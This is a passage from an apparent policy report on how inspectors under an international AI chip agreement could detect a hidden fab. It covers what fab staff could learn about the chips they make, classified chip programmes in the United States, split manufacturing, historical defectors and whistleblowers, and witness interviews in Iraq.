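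At Grimes's lowest rate, leaks by staff would contribute very little to detection. A secret project with 1,000 people would have a 4% chance of exposure in ten years. For leaks alone to raise that chance to 90%, the leak rate would have to be about 260 in a million, slightly above the rate in the FBI case. The authors expect other methods to help with detection, including much better lie detectors by 2040.

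A hidden fab would make little difference to the plan at first. The small line estimated earlier would make 72,000 usable processors a year, so it would need about seven years to match a stockpile of 500,000 diverted chips. But if the diverted chips last five years, the stockpile needs 100,000 replacements a year, and the 330 people on that line could supply most of them.

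## Could workers make forbidden chips without knowing it?

People can report a breach of an agreement only if they recognise it. Most technicians in a hidden fab, and many of its engineers, could make AI chips without learning what the chips were for, because commercial fabs already run that way. It would be much harder to keep them from noticing that they worked at an undeclared site.

The state would have to hide two things from its staff, the purpose of the chips and the fact that it had never declared the fab. Hiding either one might be enough to stop an honest employee from reporting anything, because a technician who believes that the fab is legal, or that it makes permitted chips for cars, sees nothing to report. But an employee who doesn't know that the fab is secret has no reason to hide it, and may list it on an online profile or mention it to a cousin abroad. The state could prevent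 this with a cover story like Biopreparat's, perhaps by telling staff that the site is a military plant.

### What each job reveals about the chip

Operators see the least of what they are making. Each batch of wafers arrives with a number and a product code, and the machine loads its instructions automatically. In advanced fabs the wafers travel in sealed boxes, so an operator may rarely see one.

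An etching engineer, who can already tell the process generation, would also learn the size of the chips from one look at a whole wafer. A wafer holds about sixty H100 processors. Semiconductor Digest's *IFTLE 167 IARPA Trusted Integrated Chips program (TIC); The Apple A7* (2013) gives the area of the main chip in Apple's iPhone 5S as 102 square millimetres, so about 600 of those would fit. An engineer who saw sixty large rectangles could therefore rule out a phone chip, but not a processor for ordinary servers or network equipment.

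A chip's size and process generation together give a fair estimate of its transistor count, and an American export rule relies on this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required fabs to presume that any logic chip of the 16-nanometre generation or newer was a restricted data-centre chip. Fabs had struggled to tell which export category their own products fell under, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025).

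A company that packages chips outside China and certain other countries can overcome the presumption by attesting that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The H100's processor has about 80 billion transistors, or 98 million per square millimetre. At that density, any processor larger than about 305 square millimetres would exceed 30 billion. An engineer who knew the process and had seen one wafer could do this calculation in a minute.

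Process integration engineers follow a wafer through every step and study where on it the faulty chips are. An AI processor consists largely of one computing block repeated many times. The H100 has 144 copies of its block, and Nvidia switches on at most 132 so that a few faulty ones don't ruin the chip. An integration engineer would probably notice this repetition when looking for the cause of a defect.

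Mask makers hold the full layout. In *A Survey on Split Manufacturing*, Perez and Pagliarini (2020) write that a fab with the whole layout can probably recognise some of the standard blocks in it. A skilled person can also extract a list of the chip's logic gates and connections, and work out what larger parts of it do. But this takes specialist software and someone who wants to know, so a technician who checks masks for dust could handle a whole set without learning what the chip does.

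Testers feed signals into each chip and compare the outputs with the expected ones. The designers usually write the test programme, so a technician can run it without understanding it. But the engineers who adapt it to the fab's machines would learn how many computing blocks should work, how fast they run and how the chip connects to memory.

Packagers would be hardest to fool, because several stacks of high-bandwidth memory around one large processor are nearly unique to AI chips. A state could do the packaging at another site, so that nobody in the fab saw the memory. Workers at that site would see the most revealing evidence, but they might not know where the processors came from.

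### Why fab staff often don't know whose chips they make

Contract chipmakers work for companies that compete with each other, so they already keep each customer's designs from most of their own staff. Sometimes even managers don't know who will use a chip. In October 2024, TSMC discovered that chips it had made for one customer had ended up with Huawei, which American sanctions barred it from supplying. TSMC stopped the shipments and told the American and Taiwanese governments, according to Fortune's *TSMC cuts off customer secretly funneling chips to Huawei* (2024).

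The customer was Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Clarke reported in *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find* that Sophgo had ordered a chip that matched one TechInsights found when it took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor. According to TechSpot, Reuters' sources said that Huawei had given its design to Sophgo, which passed it on to TSMC. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

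TSMC's engineers probably knew they were making a large computing chip, but not that it was for Huawei. In its next annual report, TSMC warned that its place in the supply chain limits what it can know about who ultimately uses its chips, as Bloomberg Law reported in *TSMC Warns of Limits of Ability to Keep Its AI Chips From China* (2025). It now demands detailed documents from customers who order sensitive products such as computing chips, according to industry insiders quoted by DIGITIMES. The staff who check those documents learn more about a chip's purpose than most people in the cleanroom do.

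This habit of confidentiality would help a cheating state, because engineers wouldn't find it odd to work on a product with a code instead of a name. It would also hinder inspectors, though *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) suggests that neutral third parties and ways of sharing data without exposing trade secrets could help.

### Who would notice that a fab is undeclared

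An engineer who moved from a declared fab to a hidden one would notice the lack of inspectors and monitoring equipment. Other oddities would add to the engineer's suspicion, such as chemicals that arrived through another company's warehouse, or an order not to tell former colleagues which town the fab was in.

Many of the 130 engineers on the small hidden line would come from existing advanced fabs. Its 200 technicians and operators could be local recruits who had never seen another fab. The engineers, who understand the process best, are therefore the most likely to notice that the chips are forbidden.

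If an agreement made the list of declared fabs public, any employee could check whether their site was on it. A state could block access to the list, or claim that the list omitted military plants for security reasons. It could also send officials posing as inspectors, but each of them would then know about the breach.

A secret line inside a declared fab would avoid most of these problems. The staff would see real inspectors visit, and to suspect anything they would have to notice that the inspectors never entered one hall.

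### The calutron operators

About 10,000 young women at Oak Ridge did secret work without knowing its purpose. They ran the 1,152 calutrons at the Y-12 plant, which used magnets to separate the uranium needed for a bomb from the more common kind (National Park Service, *The Calutron Girls*). Many had just left high school (Lantero 2018, *Five Fast Facts About the "Calutron Girls"*). They watched and adjusted dials. Gladys Owens, a former operator, recalled a manager saying that he could train the team but "cannot tell you what you are doing" (Explore Oak Ridge, *Who Were the Calutron Girls of Oak Ridge*). Colleagues who asked too many questions soon lost their jobs.

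The women's ignorance did not make them worse at the work. In a contest, they outperformed a group of scientists. When something went wrong, the women called a supervisor, while the scientists wasted time looking for the cause and adjusted the dials too much.

An operator in a fab can work in much the same way, by calling an engineer when a machine raises an alarm. But the engineer has to understand the process to find out why a batch failed. The Manhattan Project had the same limit. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, its top scientists and engineers wore white badges and generally knew that they were building an atomic bomb, while less senior staff with red or blue badges learned only what they needed.

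The analogy also fails because the calutron operators had nothing to compare their work with. Few people had heard of nuclear fission, and hardly anyone outside the project had seen a calutron. A technician in a hidden fab would know it was a chip factory, and might have learned from the news that some chip factories were illegal.

Keeping the operators ignorant of the purpose also did little to hide the site. Wellerstein's The Nuclear Secrecy Blog describes a worker who watched two smokestacks for two months, never saw any smoke and decided to leave. The stacks were drawing in fresh air. A laundry worker held uniforms up to an instrument and sent back any that made it click. She learned only after the bombing of Hiroshima that she had been checking for radiation. A 1943 Business Week article about the laundry called the site "probably the Army's most secret project". According to one rumour,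 Eleanor Roosevelt was building a model socialist community there.

The rumour was wrong about Oak Ridge's purpose but right that something large and strange was going on there. Under an agreement on chips, a rumour that was wrong in the same way could still be enough to bring in inspectors.

### Secret chips in known American fabs

The United States has made classified chips for more than thirty years. Its programmes show how a government can hide a product from most of the people around it, but the fabs were never secret.

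| Programme | Scale | Process generation | Clearance | Publicly known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA plant, Fort Meade, from 1990 | 1,000 six-inch wafers a month | 1,000 to 500 nm (late 1990s) | Presumably all staff | Location, equipment and output |
| Sandia, New Mexico | Two fabs, over 650 staff | 350 nm | Strictest accreditation category | Location, budget and the weapons it serves |
| IBM Trusted Foundry, 2004–15 | Small orders in commercial fabs | Down to 32 nm | Site and relevant staff | Company, sites and contract |
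| GlobalFoundries, since 2015 | $3.1 billion over ten years from 2023 | 12 nm and larger since 2018 | Varies, up to the strictest category | Company, sites and contract |
| Intel Secure Enclave, 2024 award | Up to $3 billion | Intel 18A (about 1.8 nm) | Not in Intel's announcements | Company, process and award |

The NSA opened its own plant at its Fort Meade headquarters in 1990 to make old types of component that commercial firms couldn't or wouldn't make. The NSA's website said that the plant's chips were usually highly classified and came in small lots. Yet by the late 1990s the agency was advertising the plant to other government customers, as Rhea reported in *NSA seeking new business for in-house CMOS wafer fab*. Its marketing director told a trade conference the size of the cleanroom, the process generations and the monthly output.

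A thousand six-inch wafers have the same area as 250 modern 300-millimetre ones, so the small hidden line would process about four times as much silicon as the NSA plant. The NSA plant had about 150 designs in production at once, which must have made it easier to hide the purpose of any one of them from the staff. About 15% of its large chips worked, which the marketing director described as comparable to the industry average. According to Semiconductor Digest, the government mothballed the plant in the mid-to-late 2000s.

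Sandia National Laboratories makes nuclear weapon chips that must survive intense radiation. Its silicon process received Category 1A accreditation, which requires the strictest protection, according to *Sandia receives DoD 'trusted foundry' accreditation*. In a presentation, Sandia lists more than 650 employees and about 300,000 parts for 44 products. Some of those employees do research, but the figure suggests that 330 people may be too few for a secure fab that does everything itself. Sandia's fabs received about $50 million a year in basic funding, plus money from individual weapons programmes, according to *MESA complex starts largest production series* (2015). They also had $150 million over seven years to replace ageing machines.

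The Pentagon could not afford to follow the newest processes in this way. In 2004 it and the NSA set up the Trusted Foundry programme, which paid IBM to make secret chips in its commercial fabs (Blessing, 2025, *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025*). The programme later began accrediting other companies, including designers, mask makers, packagers and testers, whose jobs are the ones that reveal most about a chip.

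Accreditation involves security clearances for the site and its personnel, according to GAO's *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (2015). Companies must also track each chip as it changes hands and protect its design from reverse engineering. The Pentagon told the House Armed Services Committee that it inspects these procedures but doesn't station its own staff in the fabs (*Assessing DOD's Assured Access to Microelectronics*, 2015).

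By August 2014 there were 64 trusted suppliers, but only IBM offered leading-edge technology. IBM was losing up to $750 million a year on chipmaking, according to one official, and later transferred the business to GlobalFoundries, a company owned by the government of Abu Dhabi. The American government put the former IBM fabs in a separate subsidiary under a special security agreement, according to the Potomac Institute. In 2017 the Pentagon still had only one fab for its most advanced classified chips, and it was limited to 32 nanometres and larger (Merritt 2017, *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs*).

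GlobalFoundries gave up on processes below 12 nanometres in 2018. It still won a third ten-year contract in 2023, according to I-Connect007's *U.S. Government Awards GlobalFoundries New $3.1 Billion, 10-Year Contract*. *From Fab to the Field*, a page on the company's website, names its accredited fabs in New York and Vermont.

Much of the lag is due to money. The Pentagon buys less than 1% of the world's chips, and a leading-edge fab needs large orders to pay for itself. In 2015 officials estimated that setting up an American source of trusted chips at 65 to 45 nanometres, already an old generation by then, would cost between $500 million and $2 billion. A state that wanted AI chips badly enough could ignore the losses, so the lag doesn't prove that a secret fab must use old processes.

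Intel's Secure Enclave programme has broken the pattern. In September 2024 the government awarded Intel up to $3 billion to make leading-edge chips for national security. The Pentagon was due to pay most of this but withdrew its $2.5 billion share, leaving the Commerce Department to cover it (Fortune, 2024). In July 2026 Intel announced that it had finished a preparatory programme in which military suppliers designed and tested prototypes on its 18A process. Customers can now move to production in the Secure Enclave. If this works, the United States will make secret chips on one of the world's most advanced processes, but in fabs that Intel advertises to commercial customers.

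These programmes are good evidence that a declared fab could make forbidden chips without most of its staff knowing. They are weak evidence about a hidden fab because, as far as the public knows, the United States never tried to hide one. It had little reason to, since no agreement prohibited classified chips.

### Splitting a chip between two fabs

American intelligence agencies also looked for a way to use foreign fabs without showing them the whole chip. A fab builds the transistors first, then adds layers of metal wiring to connect them. Without the wiring, it is much harder to tell what the chip does. Polla (2011), an official at IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research organisation, proposed in *Trusted Integrated Chips (TIC)* that a foreign fab make the transistors and the first layer or two of wiring, and that a secure American plant add the rest. The plan was to start with 130-nanometre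 chips and work down to 22 nanometres.

By 2013 six organisations had designed chips for a trial in which GlobalFoundries made the transistors and IBM's plant in Burlington, Vermont, added the wiring, according to Semiconductor Digest. Perez and Pagliarini report that chips from several such trials had almost no faults and lost only about 5% of their performance. But two fabs with compatible processes are hard to find, and some standard memory blocks need redesigning if the split between the fabs cuts through their wiring.

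It is also unclear how well the method hides a design. Design software places connected parts close together to save space, so an attacker can guess many of the missing wires by joining nearby ends. Perez and Pagliarini found that some researchers claim to reconstruct designs almost perfectly this way, while others report little success. Splitting the chip at the lowest wiring layer leaves more to guess, but the second fab then needs equipment nearly as advanced as the first fab's.

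A cheating state could divide the work in the same way. A declared fab would make the transistors, supposedly for a permitted product, and a small hidden plant would add the upper wiring. The hidden plant would need far fewer people than a complete fab, and no EUV machines if the split came high enough in the wiring. But unfinished wafers would have to leave the declared fab, where inspectors would be looking for such shipments. The declared fab's engineers would also still see the size of the chip and the repeated blocks of transistors.

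### Soviet and Chinese parallels

There seems to be no documented case of a Soviet fab that stayed unknown to the West. The Soviet Union concentrated much of its chip research and production in Zelenograd, a town near Moscow closed to foreigners, but Western governments knew what the town was for. Two engineers who helped plan it, Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, were better hidden. They were Americans from Julius Rosenberg's spy ring who lived in the Soviet Union under false names, and their identities became public in the West only in the 1980s.

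In China the nearest parallel is Huawei's group of chip plants. Huawei relied on SMIC for all its high-volume production but was preparing to run its own fabs, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. Outsiders have already found several of these plants, and the isolation of Huawei's chip teams hides only what each team is working on. China may well have fabs, unknown to foreigners, that make classified military chips. Such a fab would be a much closer precedent than anything on the American list.

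## Would an insider come forward, and could the report be trusted?

A few insiders have revealed even closely guarded weapons programmes, but foreign governments have sometimes disbelieved true reports and acted on false ones. A report from a hidden fab would therefore be most useful if it included something inspectors could check in person. In China, the lack of a safe way to deliver such a report may be as big an obstacle as the shortage of people willing to make one.

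### How a secret reaches another state

An insider recruited by an intelligence service can stay in the job, answer follow-up questions and report changes such as a rise in yield, but every contact risks exposure. A defector leaves the country first, as Pasechnik and Alibek did, and can then speak freely, but the information starts to go out of date at once. An insider can also report to an international inspectorate, which may have the right to visit the site. Another option is a journalist, who has no right to visit and can do little to protect a source, but can make the story hard for governments to ignore.

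Some secrets get out in ordinary conversation. According to Cohen and Burr (2015), the American government first learned of Israel's secret nuclear programme at Dimona in the summer of 1960, when an American corporate official talked to diplomats in Tel Aviv. A supplier to a hidden fab could accidentally reveal something in the same way.

### Vanunu's photographs of Dimona

Outsiders knew about the site but not what Israel was making there. Inspectors visited in the 1960s, but Israel had hidden its plutonium plant from them and from satellites by burying it beneath a little-used building, according to The Sunday Times' *Revealed* (1986). The newspaper's source was Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who had worked in the underground plant for nearly ten years. Security officers had questioned him several times about his politics, yet he smuggled in a camera and took about sixty photographs before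 leaving in late 1985.

The newspaper feared a hoax. It debriefed Vanunu for four weeks, sent a reporter to Israel to confirm his identity, and asked nuclear scientists to look for mistakes in his account. One of them, Frank Barnaby, found that the flow rates Vanunu quoted matched the plant's supposed output of about 40 kilograms of plutonium a year.

Scientists could also check that figure against the reactor's power. As a rule of thumb, a reactor like Dimona's makes about a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat it produces. At its supposed 26 megawatts, Dimona would make less than 10 kilograms a year. The Sunday Times concluded that Israel had probably raised the power to 150 megawatts, enough to make 40 kilograms in about nine months. The scientists estimated that Israel had 100 to 200 nuclear weapons, ten times the previous estimate.

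The checks took so long that Vanunu lost patience and approached a second newspaper, the Sunday Mirror. Its owner allegedly tipped off Israeli intelligence, according to Amnesty International. An Israeli agent lured Vanunu to Rome, where other agents drugged and kidnapped him five days before The Sunday Times published the story. He spent 18 years in prison, 11 of them in solitary confinement. *40 years later* (Hall, 2026) reports that Israel still forbids him to leave the country or speak to foreigners.

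Vanunu's evidence did not lead to an inspection because Israel had never joined the treaty that would have required one. Under an agreement on chips, a similar report could bring inspectors to the right building within days. But the inspectors would need to get the source to safety before they began checking the report.

### What Hussein Kamel said about Iraq's weapons

Lieutenant General Hussein Kamel was a much more senior source. He was Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and had run Iraq's weapons programmes, which the United Nations had ordered Iraq to give up after the 1991 Gulf War. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) was checking Iraq's disarmament. Kamel defected to Jordan on 8 August 1995, and two weeks later UNSCOM's head, Rolf Ekeus, questioned him in Amman for about three hours, according to UNSCOM's *Note for the File*.

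By then Iraq's government, assuming that Kamel would talk, had already handed over a large store of hidden documents and blamed him for hiding them. That October a British minister told Parliament that the inspectors' latest reports took account of useful information from Kamel (Hansard (1995)).

Kamel also said that he had ordered the destruction of all Iraq's chemical weapons, and that no biological, nuclear or missile weapons were left. Iraq had kept only blueprints and moulds for production, according to the transcript quoted by Asia Times (2003). Ekeus did not believe him. Iraq had never proved that it destroyed many of the weapons, and inspectors could not account for stocks of the medium used to grow bacteria, Ekeus told the BBC. As with missing plutonium, the gap could mean either a hidden stock or bad records.

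President George W. Bush and his secretary of state, Colin Powell, cited Kamel when they made the case for invading Iraq. Kamel had also said that the weapons no longer existed, but Newsweek obtained the transcript only in early 2003, as Democracy Now! reported. After the invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991.

A claim that something exists is much easier to check than a claim that it doesn't. Inspectors can visit a building where a defector says there is a fab, but they may never be able to confirm a defector's claim that the state dismantled its only secret fab last year. Kamel returned to Iraq in February 1996 after Saddam promised to pardon him, and Saddam's relatives killed him within days.

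### How Curveball's story survived

In 1999 an Iraqi chemical engineer sought asylum in Germany and told its intelligence service that Iraq was making biological weapons in laboratories mounted on trucks. His code name was Curveball. In 2007 CBS News exposed him as Rafid Ahmed Alwan, according to the National Security Archive (2007).

The Germans passed his claims to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's spy agency, and the CIA never had access to him. The DIA circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*. By October 2002 the American agencies had judged in a joint estimate that Iraq had mobile facilities for biological weapons, according to a later presidential commission's *Case Study* on Iraq. Powell described the trucks to the UN Security Council in February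 2003.

Alwan really was an engineer and had worked at the site he described, so confirming his career would only have made him look more reliable. Better checks were available. Satellite images showed a wall across the route the trucks supposedly took, but analysts put this down to Iraqi deception. Another source behind Powell's claim was a defector whom the DIA had labelled a fabricator nine months earlier.

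The commission found that the DIA had not even tried to validate the reporting of Alwan, codenamed Curveball, and that analysts had resisted any information that might undermine him because he supported what they already assumed (OnTheIssues' *Report of the Commission on Intelligence on WMDs* (2005) reproduces the findings). In 2011 Alwan told The Guardian that he had made the story up to help bring down Saddam.

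### Checking a report about a fab

Repeated reports from one person are only as reliable as that person. Suppose analysts think there is a 5% chance that a country has a hidden fab, and that a tip is ten times as likely if the fab exists as if it doesn't. One tip raises the chance to about 34%, and a second tip from an independent source raises it to 84%. If the second tip instead comes from the same person, or from someone repeating the first source's story, the chance stays close to 34%.

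The best tips contain details that can be checked against each other, as Vanunu's did. An engineer might report how many lithography machines a fab has, how many wafers it starts each month and how much gas it uses. Analysts who know what each machine can do could check whether these figures are consistent. They could then compare the tip with independent evidence, such as power lines, customs records or a group of engineers who left SMIC in the same month. An invented account would probably fail some of these checks unless an experienced engineer made it up.

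Analysts also need to decide in advance what would make them reject a report. If they treat a missing power line as proof that the state has hidden it, no evidence can count against the source. The simplest solution is to inspect the site, since under an agreement a mistaken inspection would do far less harm than a mistaken war.

### The CIA's lost sources in China

The New York Times reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 of the CIA's sources from late 2010 to the end of 2012, and that at least a dozen of them had died. Officials disagreed about whether a traitor inside the CIA had exposed them or the Chinese had broken into the system the agency used to communicate with them. Foreign Policy later reported that the system was poorly protected and that the death toll might have been about thirty.

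Suspicion fell on Jerry Chun Shing Lee, a former CIA officer who had moved to Hong Kong. He pleaded guilty in 2019 to conspiring to give defence secrets to China and received 19 years in prison, but prosecutors did not publicly link him to the deaths. If the communication system was the main cause, the sources died because of a mistake they could not have known about. A Chinese engineer deciding whether to contact the CIA today would have good reason to consider that risk.

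William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in July 2023 that the agency had made progress in rebuilding its network in China. In August, China's Ministry of State Security publicly accused the CIA of recruiting two Chinese citizens abroad. One worked for a military-industrial company that had sent him to Italy to study. The ministry said an American embassy official befriended him there and offered him money and help moving his family to the United States. China's limits on foreign travel make this kind of slow, personal recruitment harder.

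The CIA has also begun asking for volunteers in public. In October 2024 it posted instructions in Mandarin, Korean and Persian on how to contact it more safely online. In May 2025 it released two Mandarin videos, one about a senior Communist Party official who fears a purge and one about a junior employee disappointed with life under the party's leaders. In February 2026 it released another video, aimed at military officers, soon after Beijing announced an investigation into China's top general.

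Nobody outside the CIA can tell how well its appeals work. An official told Reuters in 2025 that the agency would not be making more videos if they were failing, but it would have reason to say this even if they were, since the claim makes Chinese officials suspicious of each other. The appeals seem a poor fit for fab engineers, who are less exposed to purges than generals. An engineer living on a guarded site with restricted phone access would also have trouble following the instructions.

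### Protecting whistleblowers from their own state

Insiders could make contact more safely through a formal scheme under an agreement than through spying, because the states would have consented to the scheme. Wasil and colleagues suggest financial rewards, legal support and anonymous channels, but note that a state could respond by keeping its secret project small or blocking employees' messages.

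Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that ordinary tools for secure communication don't protect people whose computers the state has compromised or whose screens it is filming. They propose an office near the employer's own that the inspectors physically control. The state would have to send relevant employees there regularly, whether or not they had anything to report. Every visit would last the same time, so a guard outside could not tell who had reported something.

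Inspectors could also let employees check what their employer had declared. An employee would read the parts about their work on a computer whose screen neither side's representatives could see, then tell the inspectors whether anything was wrong. This would let people expose a violation even if they didn't know they were part of one. For example, a mask maker at a declared fab might notice that the employer had left a set of masks off its list.

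Baker and colleagues designed the scheme mainly for large AI projects, and it would work much less well against a hidden fab. The fab's 330 workers would not be on any list, so the state would never send them to the office. But the scheme could still reach people at declared fabs who had trained them, shipped their chemicals or wondered where they had gone. It would reach more of them if the hidden fab borrowed staff from a declared one. A company as large as TSMC could not send everyone, so visits would have to focus on people in the most useful jobs. Baker and colleagues also accept that the scheme might fail if a state chose people who were loyal enough and told them little enough.

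### Asylum and rewards in the draft treaty

Article X of the draft by Scher and colleagues would protect anyone who in good faith gives credible information about a violation. This covers employees, suppliers, contractors and officials, along with their relatives and close associates. Parties could not dismiss, prosecute or imprison these people, or stop them from travelling, and no confidentiality contract could prevent them from reporting. Parties would also have to offer them and their families asylum, travel documents and a safe route out. The article's examples don't mention undeclared fabs, but a secret fab would break the treaty's rules on chip production, so reporting one would presumably count.

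Scher and colleagues say that existing nuclear safeguards contain no comparable protection. The closest precedents for asylum are American laws. A 1949 act let the CIA bring in up to a hundred defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 act offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union.

A state already breaking the treaty by running a secret fab would probably break this article too. It could arrest an engineer for some unrelated crime, or stop the engineer's family at the airport. The obligation would also apply to the United States, which would have to let an American engineer who revealed a classified chip plant leave for China. Congress seems very unlikely to agree to that.

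The draft treaty could also put a Chinese whistleblower at risk, because its technical body would pass everything it received, unfiltered, to both the United States and China. The draft tells the body to protect whistleblowers' identities, but in a compartmented project the content of a tip may be enough to identify its sender. For example, if only four people know the fab's yield, a tip that mentions it would leave the security service with four suspects. An engineer would probably be safer reporting directly to a foreign government, which the draft also allows.

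Under the other provision, challenge inspections need the consensus of the treaty's council, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection on their own territory. A veto would look suspicious, but the other side would still have only the whistleblower's word and any supporting evidence when deciding how to respond. The draft also caps inspections at 20 a year in each country, and a state could send false informants to use them up.

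The article doesn't provide for cash rewards. In their notes, Scher and colleagues say that states could pay legitimate whistleblowers, but this might look like paying citizens to betray their countries. Chinese security agencies already pay people who report spies, so an engineer's colleagues might earn money by turning the engineer in.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) runs the best-known reward scheme, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties resulting from their tips. In one case cited by Wasil and colleagues, three people shared $83 million after the bank Merrill Lynch paid $415 million. A state caught with a secret fab might pay no fine, so an agreement would need fixed rewards funded by the other parties.

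Rewards and asylum also attract liars. Curveball, for example, was an asylum seeker. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only after inspectors have independently confirmed a tip. That works for money but not for asylum, because an honest engineer needs to get out before anyone starts checking. The best compromise may be to offer temporary shelter quickly and make permanent residence depend on the witness's honesty, not on whether inspectors find a fab. Otherwise even a truthful witness would have a reason to exaggerate.

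### What thirty earlier whistleblowers had in common

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, looked at why people report wrongdoing. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers and spent 90 minutes to three hours researching most of them. The cases span 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries. The table shows how often they found evidence of each motive or deterrent.

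| Factor | Effect | Present | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral reasons | Encouraged | 87% | 13% |
| A grudge | Encouraged | 33% | 30% |
| Money | Encouraged | 27% | 0% |
| Social pressure | Deterred | 47% | 30% |
| Fear of retaliation | Deterred | 43% | 40% |
| Doubt that anyone would act | Deterred | 40% | 43% |

Most of these people had more than one motive. The low figure for money doesn't show that rewards are useless, because only four of the thirty used a legal process that could have paid them. Beri and Baker recommend generous rewards based on other research. To address the worry about false tips, they cite the SEC, which received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 fiscal year and made awards to only 47 people.

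Only four people in the sample, or 13%, sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it. Beri and Baker think the share is higher among whistleblowers in general, since those who stay anonymous seldom become famous. At least 57% of the sample suffered retaliation, most often harassment or dismissal, and four people received death threats.

The 87% figure is the share of whistleblowers who had moral reasons, so it doesn't measure how likely someone with moral reasons is to speak. If 500 workers thought a secret fab was wrong and one of them reported it for that reason, 100% of the whistleblowers would have had moral reasons, but only one in 500 objectors would have spoken. The figure is also uncertain because it comes from only 30 cases. Even if those were a random sample of all whistleblowers, the true share could be anywhere from about 69% to 96%.

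The sample leaves out people who stayed silent and people whose reports achieved nothing. At least 90% of the whistleblowers understood the general nature and scale of the wrongdoing, whereas most technicians in a hidden fab would not. Half of the whistleblowers first told someone inside their own organisation. In a secret Chinese fab, an internal report would probably alert the security service before any foreigner learned of it.

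Nearly three-quarters of the cases were American, so the sample has the same bias as Grimes's three scandals. The usual consequence of speaking out was a damaged career. Fear of retaliation was already common in these cases, so China's much harsher penalties would probably deter many more people from speaking out.

Moral conviction could also keep a patriotic engineer quiet, if they feel a duty to protect the fab. Many of the thirty whistleblowers in the sample exposed fraud or safety violations, which hardly anyone defends. The closest comparison is the one-fifth of cases from intelligence work, which show that people sometimes expose security programmes they had chosen to join. But an American who tells fellow citizens that their government is spying on them can consider it patriotic, which would be much harder for an engineer who tells a rival power where the fab is.

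Scher and colleagues hope that insiders will speak because they fear superintelligence. That seems more likely among AI researchers than among chip engineers, though the engineers might come to share the fear if their government had publicly explained why it signed the agreement. Beri and Baker recommend compulsory training and official endorsements to build trust in a reporting scheme. These measures would require a cheating government to teach its chip engineers that secret fabs were dangerous while asking some of them to run one.

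Grudges may motivate insiders in China more readily than principles do, because someone with a grudge can inform without sympathizing with the foreign power that benefits. Grudges played a part in at least a third of the cases, and Liang Mong-song's letter about SMIC also came out of a quarrel.

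## What could inspectors learn from staff lists and interviews?

An agreement could require states to list their chip specialists and let inspectors question them, so that detection would not depend on an insider coming forward. Lists and interviews would probably help inspectors decide whom to ask about, and might expose a careless cover story. They would be much less useful for getting the truth from someone who is afraid. The United Nations tried both in Iraq, where incomplete lists and frightened witnesses made the country seem to be keeping weapons it no longer had.

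The two tools work best together, because staff lists record where each specialist should be and interviews can test whether that is true. Suppose a declared fab reports that an etching engineer left in March for a battery company. Inspectors could ask to meet the engineer there. If the engineer turns up and can describe the new job in detail, the entry is probably correct. If nobody at the company has heard of the engineer, inspectors have a lead. A specialist who is named in patents or by former colleagues but missing from the list is also a lead. The same lists could also help inspectors calculate a ceiling on hidden production.

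### Iraq's incomplete lists

UNSCOM, the UN commission that inspected Iraq in the 1990s, interviewed many people from the weapons programmes. Hans Blix, who ran its successor, UNMOVIC, told the Security Council that these interviews had produced much valuable information, but that Iraqi officials had clearly intimidated some witnesses by sitting in and interrupting (Blix 2003, *An Update on Inspection*).

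The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1441* (2002) strengthened the inspectors' powers. It gave UNMOVIC and the IAEA "private access to all officials and other persons" they wanted to interview, and inspectors alone could decide whether an Iraqi government observer attended. They could also interview people outside Iraq and help them and their families travel. Iraq had to supply "the names of all personnel currently and formerly associated" with its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes.

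Blix asked Iraq on 12 December for the names of people in its weapons programmes, and Iraq handed over more than 500 that month, according to UN News' *Iraq gives UN list of scientists involved in producing weapons* (2002). Blix counted some 400 of them in the chemical, biological and missile programmes. Iraq soon added about 80 names, but the total was still roughly 14% of the more than 3,500 people UNSCOM had known of in those programmes. According to UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003), Iraq had even left out people it had named in an earlier declaration.

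UNMOVIC could tell that 3,000 people were missing from Iraq's list only because UNSCOM had spent years collecting names from interviews and documents. States that want to check a list of chip engineers would therefore need to compile their own first.

Blix wanted the names for two reasons. People could fill in the history where Iraq said it had no documents left, and it would be useful to learn that they now had peaceful jobs. Inspectors looking for a hidden fab would similarly want to know what specialists are doing now. Knowing who the specialists are can also suggest where to search. In January 2003, inspectors found about 3,000 pages in a scientist's home, many about enriching uranium with lasers. Blix suspected that Iraq was hiding papers in private houses, while Iraq said that researchers sometimes took work home.

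### Fourteen private interviews

These witnesses had not offered to talk, unlike Hussein Kamel, who defected. All 28 people whom UNMOVIC had asked for private interviews by the end of February refused at first. In January, Iraqi officials promised to encourage people to accept, and three changed their minds shortly before the next round of talks. By 7 March, ten of the 38 people asked had accepted, seven of them in the previous week, according to a statement by Blix reproduced on the website Al-Bab. When inspectors left on 18 March, they had held 14 of the 54 private interviews they had requested, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003).

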